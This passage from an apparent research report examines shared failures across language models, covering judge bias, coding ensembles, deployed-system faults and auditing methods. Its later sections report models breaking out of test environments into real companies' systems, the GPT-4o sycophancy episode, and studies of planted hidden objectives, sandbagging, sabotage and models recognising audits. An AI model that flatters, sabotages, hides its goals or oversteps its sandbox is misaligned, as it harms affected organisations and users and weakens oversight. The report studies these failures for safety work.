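Goel and colleagues found the same trend as Kim and colleagues: the more capable the models, the more similar their mistakes.

### Model judges that share the flaw

Developers often use one language model to mark another's answers, because people are slow and expensive. A judge without an answer key can only compare an answer with what it would have said itself. Suppose a judge and a model answer the same 100 questions:

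| | Judge's own answer is right | Judge's own answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model is right | 55 | 5 |
| Model is wrong | 25 | 15 |

The model's true score is 60. The judge accepts the 55 answers on which both it and the model are right, and rejects the 5 on which only the model is right. If the two chose the same wrong answer on a third of the last 15 questions, the judge would also accept 5 errors, and the score would be 60 by luck. If they chose the same wrong answer on 60% of them, the judge would accept 9 errors, and the score would be 64.

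The judge would pass 9 of the model's 40 errors, the ones the two share. A judge that also misses the word "not" would approve a summary containing the invented blood clot.

Kim and colleagues used leading models from the leaderboards as judges. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, and the inflation was often larger for models from its own company. It underrated more accurate models because it couldn't reward a correct answer to a question it got wrong.

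Goel and colleagues tested 9 models as judges of 39 models, which answered 8,707 questions in their own words. One judge, a large Qwen model, marked a small Qwen model as 71% correct and a larger Llama model as 67% correct. On the multiple-choice version, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%, so the judge ranked them in the wrong order and scored both far too high. Every judge tended to give higher scores to models more similar to itself. After the researchers controlled for the models' accuracy, the correlation between similarity and score still ranged from 0.35 to 0.65. Stopping models from judging themselves is therefore not enough to prevent this bias, because judges also favor other models that resemble them.

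Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes a way to test a checker before relying on it. The tester compares how often the checker misses flaws produced by the model it checks with how often it misses flaws from an independent source. If it misses 30% of the first kind and 10% of the second, the ratio is 3, which suggests that the two models share a blind spot. However, the first set of flaws might be harder to spot, so it would help to run an unrelated checker on both sets. Ghanem also warns that choosing a checker from a different vendor is weak evidence of independence, since vendors train on overlapping public data.

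### Votes among programs that models wrote

N-version programming tests more directly whether a mixture of models protects against errors. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write programs for 224 problems in five languages. A vote among five programs raised the share of problems with a fully correct solution from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain expected if the programs failed independently. When one model wrote all the programs, voting achieved less than 30% of the expected gain. Using different models helped much more than changing the programming language or the wording of the request.

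*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's missile experiment with coding agents, which are language models that can write, run and correct programs. The agents came from several vendors, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the original entry test of 200 cases. On a million further inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. In the most common mistake, many programs calculated the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. This mistake appeared in programs from different vendors' agents and in different programming languages.

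Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority of three. Much of that reduction came from outvoting one very bad program, which accounted for over half of all the failures. We calculate that the other 47 programs failed 173 times on average. No group of three failed more than 419 times, so voting protected well against the worst program, but it did much less to prevent failures from the common mistake.

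### Trading models and the question of the supplier

Ross and colleagues measured similarity in a task without multiple-choice options. They gave seven models 64 trading scenarios that varied in price, recent trends and analysts' views. A sensible trader buys a share that is worth $120 and costs $100, so agreement on such trades is weak evidence that models are similar. The researchers therefore removed the part of each model's trades that the gap between price and value could explain, and correlated the remainder across models.

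The correlation rose with the models' general ability on both ability scores tested. Because of the correlation, averaging the trades of many models could reduce the variance of the leftover part only from 0.021 to 0.010, the floor mentioned earlier.

The leftover behaviour isn't necessarily error, since it includes sensible responses to trends and analysts' views. The weakest model also had only three billion parameters. If weak models trade more erratically, their trades will correlate less with other models' trades, so the correlation will rise with ability even if the better models share no flaw.

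The researchers also ran the market simulations described earlier, in which language-model traders improved prices until they all read the same false commentary. The share's true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90, and in each round the commentary claimed that the displayed value was 25–30% too high. Every order moved the price in the right direction when the commentary was neutral, but with the false commentary the proportion fell to 68% for a Gemini model, 54% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 42% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

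This shows how a bad shared input can turn useful agreement into a shared error. It is weaker evidence about flaws inside the models, because the commentary told them to trade on the lower value. Each market also contained copies of only one language model, so the simulation could not show whether traders using different models would have done better.

In the 64 scenarios, whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference to the correlation. The comparison included too few same-company pairs to detect an effect as small as the 2.2 percentage points that Kim and colleagues found with 71 models, which make 2,485 pairs. Seven models make only 21 pairs. The paper lists eight models, two from each of four companies, so any seven of them include only three pairs from the same company. In Kim and colleagues' set of 20 models, the effect of the company wasn't significant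 either.

The tasks also differed. A company's models may learn similar facts from similar data, and so choose the same wrong answers in an exam, without trading in similar ways. On the evidence so far, models from the same supplier probably make somewhat more similar errors, but a shared supplier predicts this less reliably than many buyers would assume.

### Predicting shared failure from ordinary writing

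If the supplier's name is a poor guide, buyers need another way to choose models that fail differently. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) use two models' answers to ordinary open-ended requests to estimate how different the models are. They use "generative-process diversity" to mean differences between the processes that could have produced the answers, rather than differences in a single property of the answers, such as their meaning.

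Their method uses file compression. A compression program saves space by finding repeated patterns, so two texts with similar patterns take less space together than separately. Let C(x) be the compressed size of text x, and C(xy) the compressed size of the two texts joined together:

distance = (C(xy) − smaller of C(x) and C(y)) ÷ larger of C(x) and C(y)

If two texts compress to 100 and 120 bytes separately and 150 together, the distance is 50/120, or about 0.42. If they shared no patterns, they would compress to 220 bytes together and the distance would be 1.

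Some of this distance reflects only how often each character appears. Tieman and Markou therefore shuffled the bytes in every answer, measured the distances again, and kept the part of the original distance that the shuffled texts could not explain. This step is essential because, without it, models that were further apart shared slightly *more* failures.

One study compared 38 models, or 703 pairs, using 50 answers from each model to each of 100 requests. It also measured how often each pair gave the same wrong answers on ten unrelated sets of test questions. After adjustment for ability and similarity of meaning, greater distance between two models was associated with fewer shared failures on all ten sets. The average rank correlation was −0.216, with a 95% interval from −0.309 to −0.122. The evidence was less certain for individual sets, and the interval excluded zero for only four of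 them.

The measure of shared failure was 48% lower among the most distant pairs than among the closest, but even the most distant pairs shared more failures than chance predicts. The correlation of −0.216 leaves about 95% of the variation in ranks unexplained, so a buyer can't reliably use the method to predict whether two particular models will fail together. Tieman and Markou have not yet tested whether groups of models chosen this way perform better.

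Similarity of *meaning*, which might seem the natural thing to compare, did not predict shared failure once they allowed for ability.

### Other reasons for the same wrong answer

Models can agree on a wrong answer without sharing an internal cause, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Suppose a question has three wrong options, and one attracts 80% of wrong answers while the others attract 10% each. Two unrelated models that both get it wrong will agree with probability 0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1², or 66%. That is double the 33% that Kim and colleagues used as their chance rate for four-option questions.

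Tieman and Markou correct for this by checking how often the other 36 models agree with one another when they get the question wrong. This method can find a flaw that some models share, but it tends to hide one that all of them share, because they will all choose the same wrong answer and the method will classify that answer as merely tempting.

Mistakes in a test's answer key can also look like shared errors, and the effect grows as models improve. Suppose a test has 1,000 four-option questions, the key is wrong on 20 of them, and two models make unrelated errors. If each model answers 60% of the questions correctly, the two will give the same answer on about 35% of the questions where both are marked wrong, which is close to chance. If each answers 95% correctly, that figure rises to about 87%, because most of the questions where both are marked wrong now have a bad key, and both models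 usually give the same correct answer to those. Errors in answer keys could therefore explain some of the observed rise in agreement between models as accuracy increases.

Human ratings cause a similar problem. In the résumé comparison, an unusual human rating shifts every model's deviation in the same direction. If the human ratings were as noisy as the models', two models with unrelated errors would still show a correlation of 0.5, not far below the 0.65 that Kim and colleagues measured.

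Even in programming, some failures depend on how the researchers read the task. Ron and colleagues found that some Gemini programs calculated an angle differently from the reference program. The two methods are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but they gave different results under the task's rule for comparing rounded numbers, and the specification left the choice of method open.

Comparisons based on matching failures can also miss a common cause. Nogueira and colleagues inspected faulty programs by hand and found that programs that failed different tests often contained the same underlying mistake.

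Most of these studies also tested models on exam questions, programming puzzles or invented markets, without the documents, filters and other software that a finished product adds. The hiring records come from real use, but they cover algorithms from only one company.

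## Developers' reports of faults in deployed systems

Developers' fault reports describe failures in products that people were already using. Developers can examine logs, training data and servers that outsiders can't. A handful of reports is too few to establish how often faults spread, but they show how real faults got past testing and how engineers found them.

### The ChatGPT update that flattered its users

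On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it told people what they wanted to hear at the expense of honesty. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

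The fault produced different symptoms in different conversations. In one example from Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* (2025), ChatGPT appeared to tell a user that it was proud of them for coming off their medication. In another, it reassured a user who said they had saved a toaster over the lives of three cows and two cats. A clinician collecting examples of dangerous medical advice would have kept the first and ignored the second.

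OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more common. The April update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT and changed how the model handled memory and newer data. Each change had looked like an improvement on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

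In an invented example, an honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on user feedback, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. The honest answer wins by 7.4 to 6.6 if the main signal has 80% of the weight, but the flattering answer wins by 7.2 to 6.8 if the main signal has only 60%. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no experiment that removed the changes one at a time.

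OpenAI's update did well in automated tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about flattery. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, and the safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI released the update because of the good results, despite the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

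A larger trial would probably not have helped detect the flattery, because larger trials make rare failures easier to find and the flattery was common. The trial measured whether people liked the answers, and people often like flattery, so the flaw may well have improved the result.

Users noticed the flattery almost at once. PC Gamer's *ChatGPT's latest build is such a pathological ass-kisser* (2025) reproduces a post from 25 April in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the model "glazes too much". OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. The fault therefore lasted four or five days, perhaps longer, because Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* quotes Altman blaming "the last couple of" updates.

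It is less clear how many products had the flaw. OpenAI's accounts cover only ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. But other companies could also request a model called "chatgpt-4o-latest". The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* explains that this name pointed to the most recent ChatGPT model. Products that used it may have received the flattering version, but OpenAI hasn't confirmed this, so the flaw is confirmed only across the many uses of a single product.

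### How goblins got into a coding tool

A year later, OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) described how the company's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. This habit, which OpenAI traced to another reward signal, did reach a second product.

After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI began checking for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include the word in the check. "Goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT's responses, which did not seem especially alarming at the time. Mentions of goblins became more frequent with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI looked at which users were getting them.

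ChatGPT then offered a choice of personalities, including one called "Nerdy". Nerdy produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. We calculate that goblins came up about 78 times as often per response with Nerdy as without it.

OpenAI then compared training outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same tasks that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the reward for sounding nerdy favoured the outputs that mentioned the creatures. This reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, yet mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without them. OpenAI thinks the habit spread partly because later training reused some of the model's own answers as examples.

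OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, but it had started training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause of the goblin references. When employees tried GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, they immediately noticed the references, and the company added an instruction to suppress them. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did. Removing the feature where a trait is most visible may therefore leave the trait in the model.

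OpenAI could trace the habit by searching for a word, which wouldn't work for the lost "not".

### Three bugs in the software that runs Claude

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes faults in the software that serves Claude. Customers can reach Claude through Anthropic's own API (a connection through which other software sends requests), Amazon Bedrock or Google's Vertex AI. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip: Amazon's Trainium, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs.

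From 5 August 2025, the first bug sent some short requests for Anthropic's Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for very long inputs. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic distributed requests made the problem much worse. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so one person could get poor answers throughout a conversation while a colleague noticed nothing. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server.

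The second bug began on 25 August with a faulty setting on TPU servers. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens (words or pieces of words) that had no place in the answer. A Thai greeting might appear in the middle of an English response, or code might contain an obvious syntax error. The bug affected Sonnet 4 and two larger models, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1.

The third bug could have made a summary omit the word "not". Claude calculates a probability for each possible next token, then picks one at random from the likely ones. Anthropic used a fast, approximate method to find the most probable tokens. A fault in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chips, sometimes made this method drop the most probable token. Suppose a summariser has written "The scan does", and the model gives "not" a probability of 90% and "show" 8%. If the method dropped "not",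 the software would probably choose "show", even though the model's probabilities were correct.

Anthropic had seen a related problem in December 2024 and added a workaround. In late August 2025, engineers rewrote the code and removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause. This exposed the compiler fault that the workaround had been hiding. The symptoms changed with how many requests the chips processed together and whether debugging tools were on, so the same request could work once and fail the next time.

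| Fault | Period in 2025 | Anthropic's own platform | Amazon Bedrock | Google Vertex AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong servers | 5 August to mid-September | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour | At most 0.18% | Under 0.0004% |
| Out-of-place tokens | 25 August to 2 September | Affected, share not published | Not affected | Not affected |
| Lost top token | Late August to 12 September | Affected, share not published | Not affected | Not affected |

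In the worst hour, about one in six Sonnet 4 requests on Anthropic's own platform went to the wrong server. On Google's platform the rate was below one in 250,000, so a company using Claude there could honestly have reported no problems.

### Why the bugs took weeks to find

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not easily distinguish their reports from normal variation in feedback and did not open an investigation until late in the month. Complaints jumped on 29 August, and engineers did not immediately connect the increase with a change made that day to how requests were distributed.

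Anthropic also diagnosed the problem in stages. On 9 September, its status log *Model output quality* (2025) listed two bugs, both marked as resolved. Three days later, Anthropic listed another model as affected by the second bug. Its final report on 17 September described three bugs. Several faults had therefore caused what many users experienced as one decline in quality.

Anthropic's tests missed the problems partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes and partly because the tests were noisy. If a model normally scores 80% on a 1,000-question test, its score varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 1.3 percentage points. Sending 0.8% of requests to the wrong server would lower the score by only 0.64 points, even if every one of those requests got a wrong answer. Tests also can't catch a routing error if they take a different route from customers' requests. Anthropic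 has since said that it will run quality tests continuously on its production systems.

Privacy rules slowed the search too. Anthropic limits when its engineers can read conversations, especially ones that users haven't submitted as feedback. A hospital would presumably insist on limits like these, but they kept engineers from seeing many of the failures they were trying to reproduce. (A later section covers ways to analyse conversations without reading them one by one.)

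The status log lists the Claude API among the affected services, so the bugs probably reached products that other companies had built on Claude. Anthropic doesn't describe what went wrong in those products. The operators' records might have shown how a single fault appears in many applications.

### The same symptom from unrelated bugs

While Anthropic was finishing its repairs, users of OpenAI's Codex began to complain that it too had become worse. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes OpenAI's investigation, which began even though neither the company's own use of Codex nor its main product measures showed a problem.

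One bug made Codex switch languages in the middle of an answer, in one case from English to Korean. The bug was in a step that restricts which tokens the model can choose so that its output has the required structure. Fewer than 0.25% of sessions had the problem.

Stray Thai in Claude and stray Korean in Codex were reported within a few months of each other, but the faults were in different companies' software and had different causes. An investigator who sorts complaints only by what users saw could easily mistake them for a shared flaw, and could also miss a fault that is shared, like the lost "not".

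OpenAI made the search easier by removing differences between its own setup and its customers'. It moved all employees to the version the public used and removed more than 60 feature switches. It also upgraded the feedback tool so that engineers could trace a complaint to the exact hardware that produced the answer.

The team found that some older hardware performed slightly worse, and removed it. Codex also became less accurate when it had to summarise a long conversation repeatedly to make room for new messages. Some differences, such as two extra line breaks in the requests, were harmless. Tibo concluded that no single large problem explained the complaints.

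At least one outside developer disagrees. johnzfitch (2026), in *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, describes a fault in security code that runs when the Codex command-line program starts. By this account, the fault first reached users on 1 October 2025, was still there when OpenAI published its findings on 31 October, and went unreported until January. OpenAI may therefore have missed a fault in one of the products it was investigating.

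### Locating a fault from the products that still work

In 2026, users again complained that Claude Code had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, dated 23 April, traces the complaints to three changes:

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning that Claude Code did before answering, because long reasoning could make the program appear frozen. Users said they would rather have better answers, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.
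- On 26 March, it tried to save computing costs by deleting Claude's old reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour. A bug made the deletion happen again at every later turn. Anthropic fixed it on 10 April.
- On 16 April, it added an instruction that limited the length of Claude's messages. The instruction made Claude worse at coding, and Anthropic removed it on 20 April.

The changes affected Claude Code, the Claude Agent SDK (a toolkit for building agents) and Claude Cowork (an agent for work other than programming), but not direct use of the models through the API.

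Engineers can use such a pattern to narrow down where a fault is. The following table is based on the assumptions that the last group of products uses Anthropic's own servers and that the fault has had a fair chance to appear in each service.

| Location of the fault | Claude through Amazon or Google | Claude through Anthropic's API | Claude Code, Agent SDK and Cowork |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Fails | Fails | All fail |
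| Anthropic's own servers | Works | Fails | All fail |
| Software or instructions common to the three products | Works | Works | All fail |
| Claude Code's own software | Works | Works | Only Claude Code fails |

The Thai characters that appeared in 2025 fit the second row. Three models produced them on Anthropic's own platform, but the same models worked normally through Amazon and Google, so the weights were an unlikely cause. The 2026 complaints fit the third row. A fault in the model or the servers should also have affected the API, so the cause was more likely something Anthropic had added for the three products.

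A product can seem to work and still have a fault. The deletion bug appeared only after a session had been idle for more than an hour, so a tester who sent a few fresh requests would have seen no problem, even in Claude Code. A fault may also arise only when two layers interact. In this case, the API correctly carried out a mistaken instruction from Claude Code's software to discard earlier reasoning.

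The pattern is also harder to see when several faults occur at once. The three changes affected different users at different times, and their combined effect looked to Anthropic like a broad, inconsistent decline. Its report doesn't list which changes reached which products, so the table can explain the overall result better than the effect of each change.

The deletion bug also had two symptoms that users reported separately. Claude became forgetful and repetitive, and people reached their usage limits sooner than expected. Anthropic believes the second symptom occurred because the deletions prevented Claude Code from reusing stored work, so each request took more computation. A support team that sorted complaints into "quality" and "billing" could easily have filed reports of this bug under both.

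Internal use and testing again did not reproduce the problems at first. The deletion bug had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce, and one of them suppressed it in most command-line sessions. Anthropic later had its models review the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it could see all the related code, but Opus 4.6 did not.

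The instruction about length had also passed several weeks of testing. Anthropic found the harm by removing lines from the instructions one at a time and running a broader set of tests. One of these tests showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

A customer can do a simpler version of this comparison. If the hospital's summariser leaves out a "not", its developers can send the same document to the bare model several times with plain instructions. If the model makes the same mistake, the fault is probably in the model or the software that runs it. If it doesn't, they should first check their own instructions and software.

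### One contractor and four AI developers

The shared component can also be outside the product. Irregular, an Israeli company, tests the hacking skills of AI models for several leading developers. In its capture-the-flag exercises, a model has to break into an invented company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Developers believed the exercises were sealed off from the internet, but an open connection let some models break into real companies.

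On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that six of the runs, or about one in 23,500, had led to break-ins at three organisations. These incidents began in April 2026, and nobody connected them for about three months. The two organisations that Anthropic had been able to reach had not noticed the break-ins.

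On 27 July, Anthropic told Irregular about an incident. OpenAI reports that Irregular told it two days later about an incident involving OpenAI's models. Meta also learned of its incident from Irregular, and a spokesperson confirmed it on 5 August, according to *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test* (Hamit, 2026). Google confirmed on 18 September that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May. Irregular says in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) that the Google incident involved the same security issues as the others.

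Each developer saw different behavior, and any of these cases could have looked like a problem with one developer's model. One Claude model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, and another scanned about 9,000 targets. An OpenAI model attacked a website because an invented company had the same name as a real one. Gemini guessed passwords in one case and found login details in a public repository in the other two.

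Claude Opus 4.7 continued its attack after it had evidence that its target was real, whereas Gemini stopped. The open connection explains how the models could reach real companies, but not everything they did there.

Anthropic describes the cause as a misunderstanding between itself and its partner, while Meta describes it as a misconfiguration by Irregular. A source told Sabin that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on the testing procedures and safeguards.

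According to Calcalist, the incidents were so rare, and came so late in the exercises, that ordinary monitoring could easily miss them. The party that introduces a common fault may also be best placed to find out how far it has spread. No developer could see another's test runs, but Irregular worked with all four, so once it knew about one case it could look for others and warn the developers affected.

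### Faults that never become public

Most of these accounts come from companies investigating themselves, and outsiders can rarely check them. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes the measures the company took, but an outside critic told The Record, "Nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader".

Companies also decide which faults to publish, except where the law requires a report (a later section covers these duties). Google did not announce the Gemini incidents before the *Wall Street Journal* reported them. Google said its safety measures had worked because Gemini had stopped, according to Financial Express' *How Google Gemini hacked 3 companies during AI safety tests*. Futurism's *Creature Feature* notes that OpenAI explained the goblins after they attracted media attention.

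Published cases probably overrepresent faults that users can easily see, because developers can only report faults that someone has noticed. People quickly notice excessive praise or a Thai word in an English answer, but they are much more likely to miss an invented blood clot in an otherwise fluent summary.

We also can't calculate a failure rate from these cases, because nobody publishes a count of comparable releases or of the applications that depend on them. OpenAI comes closest by mentioning five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. That count covers only one model in one product, and we don't know how many of the other updates had undetected faults.

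## Tests of methods for finding hidden flaws

Developers' reports only cover flaws that somebody noticed, so they can't show how many a testing method misses. Researchers can measure this by planting flaws in models and asking other people or AI systems to find them. The share found is the method's detection rate on those flaws. Including some models without planted flaws also shows how often the method raises a false alarm. Researchers can't calculate either rate for a real product because nobody has a complete list of its flaws.

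### One hidden objective with many symptoms

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published a test of this kind, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a language model to exploit supposed errors in reward signals. Part of the training material described these errors, and further training made the model less likely to admit its objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it.

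The objective concerned how answers are scored, not any particular subject, so it could affect a recipe, a travel plan and a piece of code in different ways. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an automated investigator noticing that the model recommended bottled water too often. A company testing a travel assistant might dismiss that as harmless, and would have no reason to connect it with strange code from another company's programming tool.

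*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a later collection of test models, reports that three of the four teams found the objective. Between them, the successful teams searched the training data, examined the model's internal activity and probed its answers. Only the team that failed lacked access to the weights and training data.

Even that team had an advantage over someone who tests a single application, because it could ask the bare model about anything. The travel assistant's developers mostly ask about travel, with their own instructions in place. At best, they might collect many examples of the bottled-water habit without seeing another symptom.

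One team's failure is weak evidence, though, because the team may have been unlucky or less skilled. Anthropic later gave the same task to an AI agent, which researchers can run many times. The agent found the objective in only 13% of runs, even though it could search the training data and inspect the model's internals. Anthropic reports that both abilities were key to its successes.

Pooling the findings of many runs raised the success rate to 42%. If each run had an independent 13% chance of success, four runs would have a 43% chance of at least one success. The many runs therefore probably shared some blind spots, perhaps partly because the agent tended to fixate on its early ideas. The pooled system also had to recognise the right answer among the wrong ones, which may have lowered its success rate.

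Another of Anthropic's agents writes a test for a behaviour that a researcher has already described. In 88% of runs, its test could tell a model with the planted behaviour from one without it. The two tasks used different models, so the results aren't strictly comparable, but checking for a known flaw seems much easier than discovering an unknown one. A hospital that had heard about the lost "not" could test for it with long documents; otherwise it would have to guess what to look for.

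### Fifty-six models and fourteen behaviours

People can play a given auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) had one team look for models that deliberately did badly on tests. There were only ten models, and the paper concedes that a single team's results can't give a reliable detection rate.

AuditBench avoids this problem by using an AI agent as the investigator. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in the open model Llama 3.3 70B, each in four ways, making 56 models. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in many answers, while others are narrow, such as inventing citations about AI safety or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions.

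The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model. It examined each of the 56 models 16 times with each set of tools, and made ten guesses about the planted behaviour at the end of each run. A run counted as a success if another model judged any of the guesses to be right.

| What the agent could use in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Many varied pieces of plain text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
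| Many varied conversations in which the model writes the *user's* next message | 53.2% |
| Many varied answers that the model must continue from a given opening | 51.6% |
| Summaries of tests by Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Changes to the model's internal activity meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools used a helper model to produce varied inputs in bulk. When the agent had to invent these inputs itself, its success rate was no better than with ordinary chat. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain-text continuation, the agent never used that tool.

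The best tools work without access to the weights, but they require control over the raw text that enters the model, which a finished product rarely gives outsiders. For example, a customer using the refund assistant can't make it write the customer's side of the conversation.

That technique exposed one of the narrowest behaviours, in which a model gave only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. A tester whose users all work in hospitals would see nothing unusual in this model, and ordinary chat rarely revealed the behaviour. But when the model had to write users' messages, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, which gave the agent a reason to compare how it treated people from different companies. The agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another, both among those that Sheshadri and colleagues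 had trained less thoroughly to deny their behaviour.

The agent sometimes misread the evidence it had. One planted behaviour made a model grow more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the agent mistook it for flattery.

### What happens when the flaw is better hidden

Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent's success depended heavily on how they had planted a behaviour. On average across all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest models, which had learned from documents describing the behaviour and received the milder training against admitting it. It succeeded in 22.2% of runs on the hardest models, which had learned from example conversations and received the stronger training.

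The ranking of the tools also changed. On the easiest models, the plain-text tool succeeded 86.6% of the time. On the hardest, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the twelve made the agent less successful. A company that chose an auditing tool for its results on the easy models could therefore buy one that doesn't help on the hard ones.

The success rates also leave out most of the wrong answers. An agent can make ten guesses about one planted behaviour, get nine wrong and still succeed, but a real auditor would have to investigate all ten. Some of the guesses that don't match the planted behaviour may still be correct, because Llama has quirks that nobody planted.

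### One model invents the situation, another marks it

Petri, which Anthropic released as open-source software, comes closer to cross-application evaluation because it can simulate many different uses of one model. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes the procedure:

1. A person writes a short instruction, for example to play a hospital administrator who asks the model to review a patient's case.
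2. An auditor model invents the details, including files and software tools, and talks to the model under test. It can rewind the conversation and try another approach.
3. A judge model scores the transcript on 36 scales, such as deception of the user.
4. A person reads the transcripts with the most worrying scores.

Petri's release came with 111 instructions, which Anthropic tried on 14 models. Petri has since been part of the assessment of every Claude model from Sonnet 4.5 onwards, according to Anthropic's *Donating open source Petri*, and the UK's AI Security Institute uses it too. Anthropic has handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit.

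When a judge scored the same transcripts twice, its scores differed somewhat, with a correlation typically between 0.75 and 0.85. GPT-5 was more lenient towards OpenAI's models than other judges were, like the judges described earlier that favoured models similar to themselves. Anthropic also warns that the judge may miss subtle faults and flag harmless behaviour.

An automated auditor mostly finds what it is instructed to look for. Petri's standard instructions focus on high-stakes situations such as sabotage. In AuditBench, agents given Petri's summaries found the model that deferred to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for agents given ordinary chat. But they found the model that withheld information to protect animals in only 37 runs, compared with 60 for agents given ordinary chat, partly because they relied on the summaries instead of exploring independently. Petri could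 test how a model handles a "not" on page 40 of a document only if someone thought to write an instruction about it.

### Three saboteurs and two harmless models

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's own audit. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data, and mixed them with two harmless versions. They did not train the saboteurs to hide the sabotage.

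The three sabotaging models damaged Anthropic's own projects but left most other work alone. Two of them committed clear sabotage in fewer than 1% of coding sessions from Claude Code's users. A customer who tested either of those two on its own code would probably have found nothing alarming.

Petri produced transcripts from a set of instructions, about 2,100 from about 700. Its overall report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteur models. A researcher then read the highest-scoring transcripts and classified all five models correctly within two hours. The chance of doing so by coin toss is 1 in 32.

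Petri's summaries of individual transcripts almost always mentioned the sabotage, but it disappeared when the results were combined. If 20 of 2,100 transcripts score 10 for sabotage and the rest score 2, the average is 2.08. Nobody would notice that, especially since the harmless versions also misbehaved in various ways. The fifty teams that pooled their test results faced the same problem.

The models under test may also recognise an audit. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) measured how easily Petri's transcripts can be told apart from real use. Petri's coding audits had a "realism win rate" of only 4.6%, which rose to 32.8% when the auditor had the instructions, tools and code from real deployments. The rate of cheating on the coding tasks did not change significantly, so the audits' lack of realism had not obviously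 distorted that rate.

### How many reported problems are real

The sabotage test included only two harmless models, so it couldn't measure the rate of false alarms very precisely. In a larger test from medicine, *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) built eight programs that predict how stroke patients will fare, then made 24 copies with one planted flaw each. One kind of flaw lowered the predicted risk for a particular group of patients, so that a risk of 50%, for example, became 27%.

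GPT-6 Astra audited each of the 32 programs three times. It could only submit patients' details and read the predictions, and its instructions did not mention planted flaws. It found the flaw in 69 of 72 audits, or 96%. The three audits of each program always agreed, so all three misses involved the same flaw, and repeating the audit with the same auditor did not help find it.

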